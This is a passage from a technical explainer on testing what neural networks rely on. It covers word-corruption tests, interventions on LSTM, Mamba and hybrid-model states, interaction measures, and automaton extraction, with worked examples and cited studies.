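For the general model, the edits by the two Pythia models are about as ordinary as the original sentences, while nearly all the sentences with mask or unknown-word tokens are unusual. The choice of replacement also affects which scoring methods appear more faithful. With the general model, the three editors gave largely the same results, whereas the other replacements often gave conflicting ones.

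For the model trained on film reviews, hardly any sentence counts as unusual, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that specialised training makes a model less sensitive to changes in style. Gaps could therefore do little harm to its predictions. But the same training can also weaken a model's ability to recognise unusual text, so a low percentage may reflect poor detection more than how ordinary the sentences are. A recurrent classifier doesn't assign probabilities to sentences, so an experimenter would have to use a separate language model, which would measure how unusual a sentence is for that model and not for the classifier.

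These edits add evidence for another class, as did the adversarial replacements that Papernot and colleagues used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may exploit a shortcut in the classifier to change its prediction. If an editor changes "demolition was the cause of terror" to "demolition was a part of terror" and a network then predicts the part-whole relation, the network may be responding to "a part of" and may never have used "cause of".

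## Blocking a word's influence inside the network

An experimenter can avoid the new evidence that edits introduce by leaving every word in place and changing what the network stores as it processes them.

### Where to intervene

The experimenter can change a word's contribution to the state, a single number in the state (a unit), or the whole state. The earlier network with one hidden number shows how these choices differ. Its inputs are 4, 2 and 1, and it keeps half of its old state when that state is above 3 and nine tenths when it is lower.

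| Change | State after word 1 | After word 2 | After word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Blank the second word | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Blank it, but keep the same shares as in the intact run | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove only its contribution to the last state | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Replace the state after word 2 with 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Ordinary blanking lowers the final state by only 0.2, as before. Reusing the shares recorded from the intact run lowers it by 1, the word's actual contribution. In an LSTM, the equivalent is to hold the later gates and the later new content at their recorded values. This removes exactly one term from the sum that Murdoch and Szlam use to score words.

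Removing only the word's contribution to the last state leaves the state after word 2 at 4. This doesn't change the final number here, but it matters in a network with several layers. The next layer receives the state at every position, so the word can still affect the result at the end of the sentence through the positions in between.

Replacing the whole state with one from another sentence has the same effect as swapping in that sentence's opening words. The network reaches a state of 6 after inputs of 4 and 4, so the last row gives the same result as replacing the second word with a 4. This holds for any recurrent network that reads in one direction, because the state is all it keeps of the earlier words. The method gives new information only when part of the state comes from one text and part from another.

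Silencing a unit means setting it to zero at every step. This removes whatever the unit stores about any word, so it tests part of the network rather than a particular word.

### Correcting the state during reading

Researchers developed several of these methods on LSTMs in 2018 and 2019, using subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained simple classifiers to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural from the internal values of a next-word-prediction LSTM with two layers of 650 units. Classifiers given the second layer's cell values were right 91 per cent of the time on sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and 65 per cent where it did the reverse.

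Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each position in sentences with five words between the subject and verb, where the third word was a noun that differed from the subject in number. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before the misleading noun appeared. After that noun, their accuracy fell below chance. This suggests that many errors begin when the LSTM first stores the subject's number.

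To test this, they paused the LSTM after the subject and compared the classifiers' predictions with the correct number. They then moved the hidden state and the cell a small step in the direction that reduced the classifiers' error $E$:

$$h' = h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad c' = c - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial c}.$$

The LSTM read the rest of the sentence normally. Before the correction, it slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests" in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The correction lowered the log-probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and hardly affected "suggests" or the words in between.

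The share of the original test sentences with the correct verb rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent, but this was only three more sentences, from 32 to 35 out of 41. Nonsense versions of the same sentences, made by substituting random words of the same grammatical type, provide better evidence because there were 369 of them. The share with the correct verb rose from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent, or from 261 to 279 sentences.

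The correction shows that changing the information about number in the state changes which verb the LSTM gives a higher probability several words later. The classifiers' accuracy alone shows only that the state contains this information. Comparing the correction with a change of the same size in a random direction would have been useful.

The distinction between containing information and using it also matters in other networks. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) altered what the transformer BERT encodes about whether a word is inside a relative clause, such as "the officers love" in "the skater the officers love is happy". All of BERT's layers encoded this information, but only changes in the middle layers affected its choice of verb as English grammar would predict.

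Giulianelli and colleagues' correction requires the experimenter to know the right answer. In *Recoding latent sentence representations*, Ulmer (2019) tried to automate the correction by adjusting the network's state at every step, during both training and use. The adjustments relied on signals such as the probability the network had assigned to the latest word or the uncertainty of its predictions. The resulting language models were only slightly better than an ordinary LSTM. The earlier gains may therefore have depended on correcting one known feature at a well-chosen moment.

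### Silencing single units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that store number in the same LSTM. They silenced each of the 1,300 units in turn and measured the percentage of sentences for which the LSTM chose the correct verb. The sentences were built from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units stood out. Silencing unit 776 lowered this percentage only when the subject was plural, and silencing unit 988 lowered it only when the subject was singular.

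| Example | Intact | One unit silenced |
|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 (unit 988) |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 (unit 776) |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 (unit 776) |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 54.0 (unit 988) |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 (unit 776) |

In most cases where the nouns differ in number, removing one unit lowers the LSTM's accuracy almost to chance. Normally, the unit's input gate opens at a subject of the right number and then closes, so later nouns don't change the cell's value. The forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, so the cell retains that value.

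Another unit, 1150, seems to control this timing. It is active from the subject to the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to the gates of both number units are far stronger than most others, and push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. Removing words alone could show that the verb depends on "boy", but not how the LSTM protects that information from "cars".

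In short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", silencing any single unit made little difference. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that store the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. Silencing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than silencing random groups of ten. These units can substitute for one another, like "dull" and "boring" in the earlier review.

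These ten units also complicate Giulianelli and colleagues' explanation of the LSTM's errors. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two long-range units are almost always right, even when the LSTM chooses the wrong verb, and suspect that the short-range units interfere. The two explanations may be compatible, because Giulianelli and colleagues' classifiers used all the units in a layer, so their correction may have worked partly by weakening misleading evidence from short-range units. The two groups also tested different kinds of sentences, one using natural text and the other templates.

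*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which several components carry the same information. Replacing the contents of any one of them changes the output, but removing any one does not. When there is such redundancy, replacement can therefore overstate a component's role, and removal can understate it.

Changing one component at a time can also hide interactions. Suppose unit A feeds unit B, both normally have the value 1, and B always takes the value of A unless the experimenter fixes it. Consider two possible rules for the output:

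$$a + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad a + b + (a-1)(b-a).$$

If the experimenter sets A to 0, B also becomes 0 and both rules give 0. If the experimenter sets only B to 0, both rules give 1. The rules differ only when A is 0 and B stays at 1, which requires setting both. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, looked for such interactions in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, changing two components together made the predicted interaction over ten times more visible than changing one at a time. But such interactions can be small. In a well-studied part of GPT-2, changing one component typically altered the effect of the next by only 2.62 per cent.

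### Cutting the path between two tokens

State space models allow a more precise cut than LSTMs. In simplified form, a layer computes its state $h_t$ and output $y_t$ from its input $x_t$ as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

In the language model Mamba, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the layer's current input but not on its previous state. The output at the last token is therefore a sum with one term for each token:

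$$y_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} C_n A_n A_{n-1}\cdots A_{j+1} B_j x_j .$$

Deleting the term for token $j$ blocks its path to the last token in that layer and leaves every other term unchanged. In an LSTM, the experimenter would first have to hold the gates constant, because they depend on the previous hidden state.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) used a less selective method in an earlier study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. They replaced a token's input to the state update with an average over 10,000 tokens, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. This blocks the token's influence on every later token, not only the last. They considered it difficult to cut a single path because Mamba also has a convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours before the state update. Blocking the tokens that specify a relation, such as "professionally played" after an athlete's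 name, in the early and middle layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to half. Blocking the name also had a strong effect much later, in layers 43 to 48.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut the individual paths by setting the corresponding terms to zero. They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models they compared completed correctly. In each test, they blocked the paths from one group of tokens to the last token in nine neighbouring layers at once.

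Blocking the subject, here "Beats Music", clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2, most strongly in layers somewhat past the middle. The tokens that state the relation mattered mainly in the later layers of the Mamba models but in the earliest layers of GPT-2. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt, whatever it was.

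The two versions of Mamba differed most at the last token. This token affects itself through the state by its own term in the sum, $C_n B_n x_n$, and also reaches the output by routes that bypass the state. Blocking the path through the state in Mamba-1's later layers first reduced the probability of the correct answer. But when the block covered the last nine layers, the probability rose to nearly 1, no matter how low it had been before. Endy and colleagues traced this rise to the last layer but did not explain it. Mamba-2 did not show the same dependence on its last token.

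They also tested which parts of the state carry the subject's information. Each feature in a layer decays at its own rate, so they separately blocked the slowest-decaying third and the fastest-decaying third. Blocking the slow features had nearly the same effect as blocking all the features, while blocking the fast ones did almost nothing. This is expected if the information has to survive several steps.

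The cut is less complete than the formula implies, because the convolution has already mixed part of the subject into neighbouring steps, whose paths stay open. The overlapping windows in Gupta and Schütze's network cause similar mixing. Blocking nine layers at once also makes it hard to tell which of them matters. Nine layers are 37.5 per cent of the layers in the smallest Mamba-1 model, and Endy and colleagues recommend a narrower window for small models.

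### Swapping memory in hybrid models

The attention layers of a hybrid model store information about each earlier token separately, so an experimenter can change the recurrent state without changing the attention memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). After each model processed a context, they reset one of its two memories and then asked it a question.

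With only the attention memory, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their normal accuracy at looking up an item in a list or small dictionary, but with only the recurrent state they never succeeded. When told which language to answer in, they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy with the recurrent state alone, compared with about 1 per cent with the attention memory alone. After "Answer only in French", a model with only its attention memory could name French as the required language but still answered in English.

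Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that resetting one memory creates a mismatch that never occurs in normal use, so they also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from a second. The two contexts contained different dictionaries and asked for different languages. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language of the second. Both memories came from ordinary text, so damage from the reset is unlikely to explain the result.

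They conclude that a hybrid model can't look up particular items in its recurrent state. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found exceptions. In one of their stories, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, and the model must say where the ball is. After the last attention layer had processed the question, they replaced the memory of the remaining recurrent layers with memory from one of two other prompts. One had the same facts, and the other swapped Alice's and Bob's locations. Both prompts contained the same words, so comparing them isolates the effect of who is where.

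In four of seven hybrids, the swapped memory raised the odds of "kitchen" against "garden". The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where the odds were multiplied by 2.7. Swapping two places unrelated to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06, so the layers were responding to the relevant fact rather than to the swap itself.

This does not necessarily contradict Afendulev and colleagues. The swap usually left "garden" as the top answer because attention had already put it well ahead, so a test that counts only correct answers would not have detected the effect. The two groups also used different models, and three of Kale and colleagues' seven hybrids showed no effect.

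### States the network never reaches by itself

Changing a network's state instead of its input avoids unnatural sentences, but it can produce states that the network would not normally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this happens easily even when every replacement value comes from a real input. Suppose each of a network's states is a pair of numbers that always lies within 1 of the origin. Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues also found states outside the natural range when they applied three common intervention methods to trained models.

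Such a state can be harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part. But it can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a later unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The unit's value is 0 for every natural state of both classes, so the unit doesn't affect the network's ordinary predictions. The experimenter takes the state (0, 0, 1, 0) from class B and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). In the new state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit's value is 0.5. The network now predicts class A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because of a unit that natural inputs never activate.

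The same concern applies to the LSTM studies. When the subject is singular, unit 988 normally stores its grammatical number while unit 776 stores little. Silencing unit 988 leaves both units near zero, which is probably rare between a subject and its verb. The resulting accuracy of about 54 per cent is what we would expect if the information had simply disappeared, but the unusual combination could also have disturbed the network. The rise to nearly 1 in Mamba-1 is harder to interpret, because it may reveal what the last layer normally does or may be an artefact of a state that Mamba-1 never otherwise produces. Endy and colleagues accept that their cuts are unnatural but argue that effects confined to certain layers point to specific missing information.

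Resetting a recurrent model's state to zeros could lower its performance even if the discarded text contained nothing useful, because zeros are not a neutral starting point. The language model in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025), for example, performs much better on one test when the prompt begins with the marker that normally separates documents. Two markers in a row help even more, although they never occur together in the training data.

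Swapping in states from matched texts, as Kale and colleagues did, reduces the risk. For methods that learn which part of a state to replace, Grant and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty when the altered state differs from natural states that have the intended properties. In a small artificial task, this reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still had the intended effect over 99 per cent of the time. Unusual units can still become active when the distance is small, so they also recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts. In an extension of their example, the altered state leads to class A in some contexts and to a third class in others.

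## When a corruption test shows that a pattern is used

A corruption test changes only the input and keeps the network fixed. So if the probability of the cause-effect relation falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when an experimenter blanks "cause of", the blanking caused the fall. But the fall doesn't show that the network treats "cause of" as a unit, since it may respond to "cause" alone or to each word separately. And if the probability had stayed at 0.9, the network might still have used the phrase, because the other words could have been enough.

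### Causes that removal misses

Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* why removing one thing at a time can miss a cause. Most experiments on neural networks rely on the assumption that an effect depends on a cause if the effect occurs with the cause and would not have occurred without it. In a standard problem case from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would shatter it. Under this assumption, the shattering depends on neither rock, because if either were removed, the other would still shatter the bottle.

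In a variant that philosophers call preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first. Gates could produce something similar in a recurrent network. After the network reads "cause of", a gate might close and keep later evidence out of the state. If the experimenter blanks "cause of", the gate stays open and a later phrase supplies the evidence instead. We can't tell from the output alone whether this happened or both phrases contributed, but we might be able to tell from the hidden states in the intact run, because they show whether the later phrase changed the state.

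Dependence also isn't always transitive. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a word can change the next hidden state, and that state can affect the output, without the word changing the output. A large omission score is therefore not enough to show that a prediction depends on a word, because it measures only the change in the hidden state.

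Mueller recommends adding a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Removing Billy's rock makes no difference when Suzy also throws, but adding it when she doesn't breaks the bottle. It is less clear how often redundancy matters. Mueller notes that the effects of components inside networks often add up, in which case removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But words can be redundant, as in a beer review where Carter and colleagues found three sufficient subsets.

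### Four versions of one sentence

An experimenter can distinguish redundant words from words that are effective only in combination by running four versions of the sentence through the network: intact, with "cause" corrupted, with "of" corrupted, and with both corrupted. The table shows made-up probabilities that three possible networks might assign to the cause-effect relation.

| Version | Redundant words | Jointly required words | Separate contributions |
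|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "cause" corrupted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "of" corrupted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both corrupted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last row compares the effect of corrupting both words with the sum of the separate effects:

$$I = p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}} + p_{\text{both}} .$$

For the redundant words this is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. Corrupting only one word at a time would have no effect in this network, and an experimenter might conclude that neither word matters. Corrupting only the whole phrase would produce the same fall of 0.8 in all three networks, so an experimenter couldn't tell them apart. Only the network that requires both words together fits the claim that it responds to "cause of" as a phrase.

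An interaction of 0 can also mean that only one of the words affects the probability. If corrupting "cause" lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, corrupting "of" left it at 0.9, and corrupting both gave 0.1, the interaction would be 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0. The experimenter should therefore report all four probabilities along with the interaction.

The result also depends on the scale. In the earlier softmax example, two words each contributed 3 to a class's lead of 4. The four probabilities are 0.98, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.12, which give an interaction of −0.36, as if the words were partly redundant. The corresponding leads are 4, 1, 1 and −2, which give an interaction of 0. The words' effects add up on this scale, so the apparent redundancy comes from the softmax.

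Gupta and Schütze's network gives another reason to measure scores as well as probabilities. They trained it with a ranking loss, which pushes the correct class's score above 2.5 and the highest wrong score below −0.5. If the correct class scores exactly 2.5 and the other 18 classes all score −0.5, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.53. If only one wrong class scores −0.5 and the rest score far lower, the probability is 0.95. A corruption could therefore change the probability considerably by shifting only the scores of classes far below the correct one.

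Saphra and Lopez measure interaction inside an LSTM instead of at its output. They use contextual decomposition to calculate the part of the hidden state that comes from each word, $h_A$ and $h_B$, and the part that comes from the pair, $h_{AB}$. The measure is

$$\frac{\lVert h_{AB} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{AB}\rVert} .$$

If the separate parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the measure is 0 when the pair's part is (1, 1) and 0.45 when it is (2, 1). In an LSTM trained on Wikipedia text, words the same distance apart in a sentence generally interacted less if they were further apart in its grammatical structure. "Cause" and "of" are close in both respects, so they would probably interact even in a network that has nothing to do with causal relations. The measure is also never negative, so it can't distinguish words that are redundant from words that are needed together.

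### Estimating dependencies from many altered sentences

In the four-version test, the experimenter must choose the words in advance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, instead alter a whole sentence in many ways and estimate which input words affect which output words. They designed the method for models that produce a sequence, such as translation systems.

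To alter a sentence, they use a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes a sentence as a vector with some random variation and decodes the result into a similar sentence. From "Students said they looked forward to his class", for example, it produced "Producers said they looked forward to his cities". They run about 100 such variants through the model. For each word $y_j$ of the original output, they then fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the word still appears:

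$$P(y_j \text{ appears}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \theta_{ij}\, z_i\Big).$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the variant contains the original input word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_{ij}$ estimates how strongly that word affects $y_j$. A final step groups the input and output words so that links are strong within groups and weak between them.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the method on a dependency they had planted. They took about 6,000 pairs of English and French sentences in which the French used informal forms such as "tu", and added "However" to the start of each English sentence. They then trained a translation model on these pairs and a million others without "however". When the model translated "However, you might think this is good" informally, the method linked "However" to the informal French words. Removing "However" switched the translation to the formal style, so the corruption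 test confirmed the method's estimate.

However, the regression has no term for interactions. If an experimenter adds a constant and fits it to equal numbers of the four versions in the table above, each word gets a coefficient of 2.9 whether the words are redundant or jointly required. The regression does detect redundant words, which single-word tests miss, because some variants lack both words. But it needs another term, for the product $z_1 z_2$, to distinguish these cases. The coefficient of that term would be −4.4 for redundant words, 4.4 for jointly required words and 0 for separate contributions.

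A regression also needs variants in which the words change independently, but a variant of the demolition sentence would often lose "cause" and "of" together, and the nouns might change at the same time. If the experimenter has already chosen a phrase, making the four versions directly is simpler.

### An experiment on "cause of"

Gupta and Schütze suggested corrupting their patterns but did not do it. To test "cause of" in their network, an experimenter would start with sentences that contain the phrase but were not used to extract it. Unlike the examples in the paper, these should include sentences that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

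The experimenter would then make the four versions of each sentence by deleting words, blanking them and replacing them with likely alternatives. Each change should be made before building the overlapping windows. The extracted pattern also contains the marker that opens the second noun. Corrupting the marker could lower the probability simply by hiding where the noun begins, so the main test should leave it intact. A separate test of all three items would need eight versions.

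The same corruptions should also go to control phrases of equal length from the same sentence. In the demolition sentence, "was the" is a good control because it also stands between the two nouns. "Way of", which comes later in the full sentence, has the same grammatical form as "cause of" but lies outside the nouns. The effect specific to the pattern is

$$E = \big[s(X) - s(X_{\setminus \text{pattern}})\big] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\big[s(X) - s(X_{\setminus c})\big],$$

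where $s$ is the score of the cause-effect class and $m$ is the number of control phrases. If blanking the pattern lowers the score by 3 and blanking two controls lowers it by 0.8 and 0.2, the specific effect is 2.5. Controls near the pattern deserve more weight than distant ones because a word's effect depends on its position.

Some replacements should preserve the relation and others should remove it. "Demolition led to terror" still describes a cause, while "demolition came up alongside terror" doesn't. A network that gives both the original sentence and the "led to" version a high score may have learned both phrases. Gupta and Schütze's list for this relation also includes patterns with "leads to" and "resulted in". If the prediction stays the same after a replacement that preserves the relation, the network can make that prediction without the original words, but it may still use them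 when they are present.

### Putting the phrase in new sentences

Removing "cause of" tests its effect only in sentences that already contain it, where the nouns may suggest a causal relation anyway. The experimenter can instead vary the phrase and the nouns separately. "The courtyard was the cause of the castle" is absurd, but its nouns suggest a part and a whole rather than a cause and an effect. If its cause-effect score is much higher than that of "the courtyard was the size of the castle", the phrase affects the score even without nouns that suggest causation. The experimenter can also test sentences that contain the phrase but have a different correct label, such as "the report on the cause of the fire" when the network has to classify the relation between "report" and "fire".

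Saphra and Lopez trained LSTMs on an artificial task that shows why new contexts matter. Whenever one special symbol appeared, a second always followed after a span of other symbols, much as "or" follows "either". For some LSTMs, each span also appeared often by itself in the training data, so they could memorise the spans. When tested on new spans, these LSTMs failed to predict the second symbol, while LSTMs trained without the extra repetitions generalised better.

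Removing the opening symbol from a familiar example would probably have lowered the prediction in both groups. In the first group's training data, each span occurred about 1,000 times without the opening symbol and only about 10 times with it, so the span alone was poor evidence. A removal test on familiar examples could therefore have made it look as if both groups had learned the general rule. Similarly, a relation classifier might depend on "cause of" only when that phrase appears in familiar surroundings.

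Tests that insert a pattern into new sentences also need control phrases, because an inserted word can change a prediction for several reasons. *Normal vs. Adversarial* (2021) examined 3,868 sentences in which deliberately chosen word changes had made a relation classifier err. In 58 per cent of them, the new word had a superficial association with the wrong label, as "birth" did with the relation between a person and their parents. The rest may reflect other weaknesses, including sensitivity to odd wording. An experimenter should check that "cause of" raises the cause-effect score more than other phrases of the same length do when inserted in the same place.

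### How many sentences and how many networks

A claim about a class needs many sentences. Suppose the effect on the class probability varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 20 sentences, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the average, so an average of 0 is still compatible with a modest effect. With 200 sentences, it extends about 0.03. The experimenter should decide beforehand how small an effect would count as no effect. They should also look at the individual results, because rises in some sentences can cancel falls in others.

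Retraining a network from different random starting weights shows whether its training data and design reliably produce the same behaviour. If one network relies on "cause of" and nine retrained copies don't, the claim about the first network is still true, but the data and design don't reliably produce that reliance. The design can also affect which words a network relies on. Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM and a convolutional network on the same beer reviews and found that the sets of words sufficient for one were usually not sufficient for the other. The convolutional network often relied on general praise such as "very nice", while sets such as "complex aroma" came mostly from the LSTM.

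Training copies on corrupted text is less informative about the original network. Li and colleagues found that a network for labelling words relied heavily on one number in each word vector. When they removed that number and retrained the network, it relied on another instead. Removing both and retraining again did not reduce accuracy, even though the original network had used the first number. The experimenter should therefore train the copies on intact sentences and corrupt the text only afterwards.

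The next table shows how to interpret the main possible results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Corrupting both words lowers the score far more than corrupting control phrases, whatever the method | The network uses at least one of the words in these sentences |
| The interaction is also clearly positive on the score scale | The words have more effect together than separately |
| Control phrases have equally large effects | The damage may matter more than the phrase |
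| Only deletion has a large effect | The shorter sentence or the new neighbours may explain it |
| Removal has no effect, but insertion raises the score | The network responds to the phrase, but other evidence was enough in the original sentences |
| Removal and insertion both have effects close to 0 in many varied sentences | The network probably doesn't use the phrase for this class |

Supporting the claim that the network recognises cause and effect by the phrase "cause of" would require the first two results in the table and a rise in the score when the phrase is inserted into varied sentences. If word order matters, swapping the two words should also lower the score. The last result in the table would be strong evidence against the claim, but the phrase might still have an effect in some untested context.

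### A similar experiment on transformers

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran a similar experiment on the transformers BERT and RoBERTa rather than a recurrent network. They trained the models on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They used a language model to propose superficial patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and to write each as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. They then used statistical tests on two separate parts of the data to select ten patterns that correlated with a label.

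Ravuru and Srivastava first looked at examples that contained a pattern but whose correct label was not the one that usually goes with it. A model that uses the pattern should choose the usual label too often on these examples. They then had a language model remove the pattern with as small an edit as possible while preserving the correct label. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. A pattern passed if removing it lowered the probability of the usual label significantly and by more than a small minimum.

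Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same for three random seeds. The pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second failed for both models, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction in the data by ten. This is direct evidence that a strong correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern, and that models trained on the same data can use different patterns.

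The language model's edits are limited evidence about individual patterns because they can't hold the rest of the text fixed, and when several patterns occurred together, the edits targeted them all at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper bound on each pattern's contribution. In a separate test on toxic comments, all ten patterns passed when removed together with others, but one failed for BERT when it was removed alone.

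On film reviews, none of the testable sentiment patterns passed for BERT, out of five in one dataset and eight in another, and the average changes in probability were below 0.01. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are genuine evidence for the label, not superficial shortcuts. But their edits had to preserve the sentiment. Replacing "wonderful" with another word of praise removes the pattern but leaves much the same evidence, so the prediction should hardly change even if the model had relied on "wonderful". The result shows that BERT didn't need those exact words. It doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that removing sentiment words altogether strongly affected their LSTMs.

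### Searching for disagreements

Even a large sample of sentences may miss the cases in which a pattern fails. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies a stricter test that looks for inputs on which an extracted rule and the network disagree. The rule is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads symbols one at a time, changes state according to fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end.

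An algorithm called L* builds the automaton by querying the network about selected sequences. Weiss and colleagues compare each proposed automaton with a second, coarser description of the network, made by grouping similar hidden states. When the two descriptions give different results for a sequence, they run the network on it. If the automaton was wrong, L* uses the sequence to revise it. If the grouping was wrong, they split one of the groups and resume the search. They repeat this until the two descriptions agree or time runs out.

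They trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise sequences with correctly matched brackets, then extracted automata from both networks with this search and with random sampling, allowing 400 seconds for each. On the training sequences, the automata from the search agreed with both networks 99.98 per cent of the time. The automata from random sampling agreed with the GRU 87.12 per cent of the time and with the LSTM 94.19 per cent of the time.

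The search also found faults in networks that seemed perfect. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new disagreement in 400 seconds. The claim that the LSTM required an @ sign would have been consistent with all 42,000 examples, but false.

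Searching for exceptions to a pattern such as "cause of" requires a precise rule. The rule could be that any sentence with "cause of" between its two nouns gets the cause-effect label, or only that the phrase raises the score of that class. The difference matters for a sentence that Murdoch and Szlam print, which begins "This is a great subject for a movie" and then complains that Hollywood wasted it. "Is a great" normally signals a positive review, but the LSTM correctly labelled this one negative. That contradicts a rule that the phrase always produces a positive label, although the phrase may still have raised the positive score.

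An experimenter could test the weaker rule by keeping "cause of" in place and repeatedly changing other words to reduce the difference between the scores with and without the phrase. If the difference reached 0 or became negative, the sentence would be a counterexample. The changes would have to keep the sentence natural, because the rule's failure on a meaningless string of words would be weak evidence that it fails on ordinary text.

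The search is much harder with language than with brackets or email addresses. Weiss and colleagues worked with alphabets of at most 38 symbols, while a relation classifier's vocabulary has thousands of words. Even for the email LSTM, they couldn't extract an automaton in 400 seconds that represented the network well. Any counterexample they find is real, since they check it on the network itself, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the rule and the network agree everywhere.
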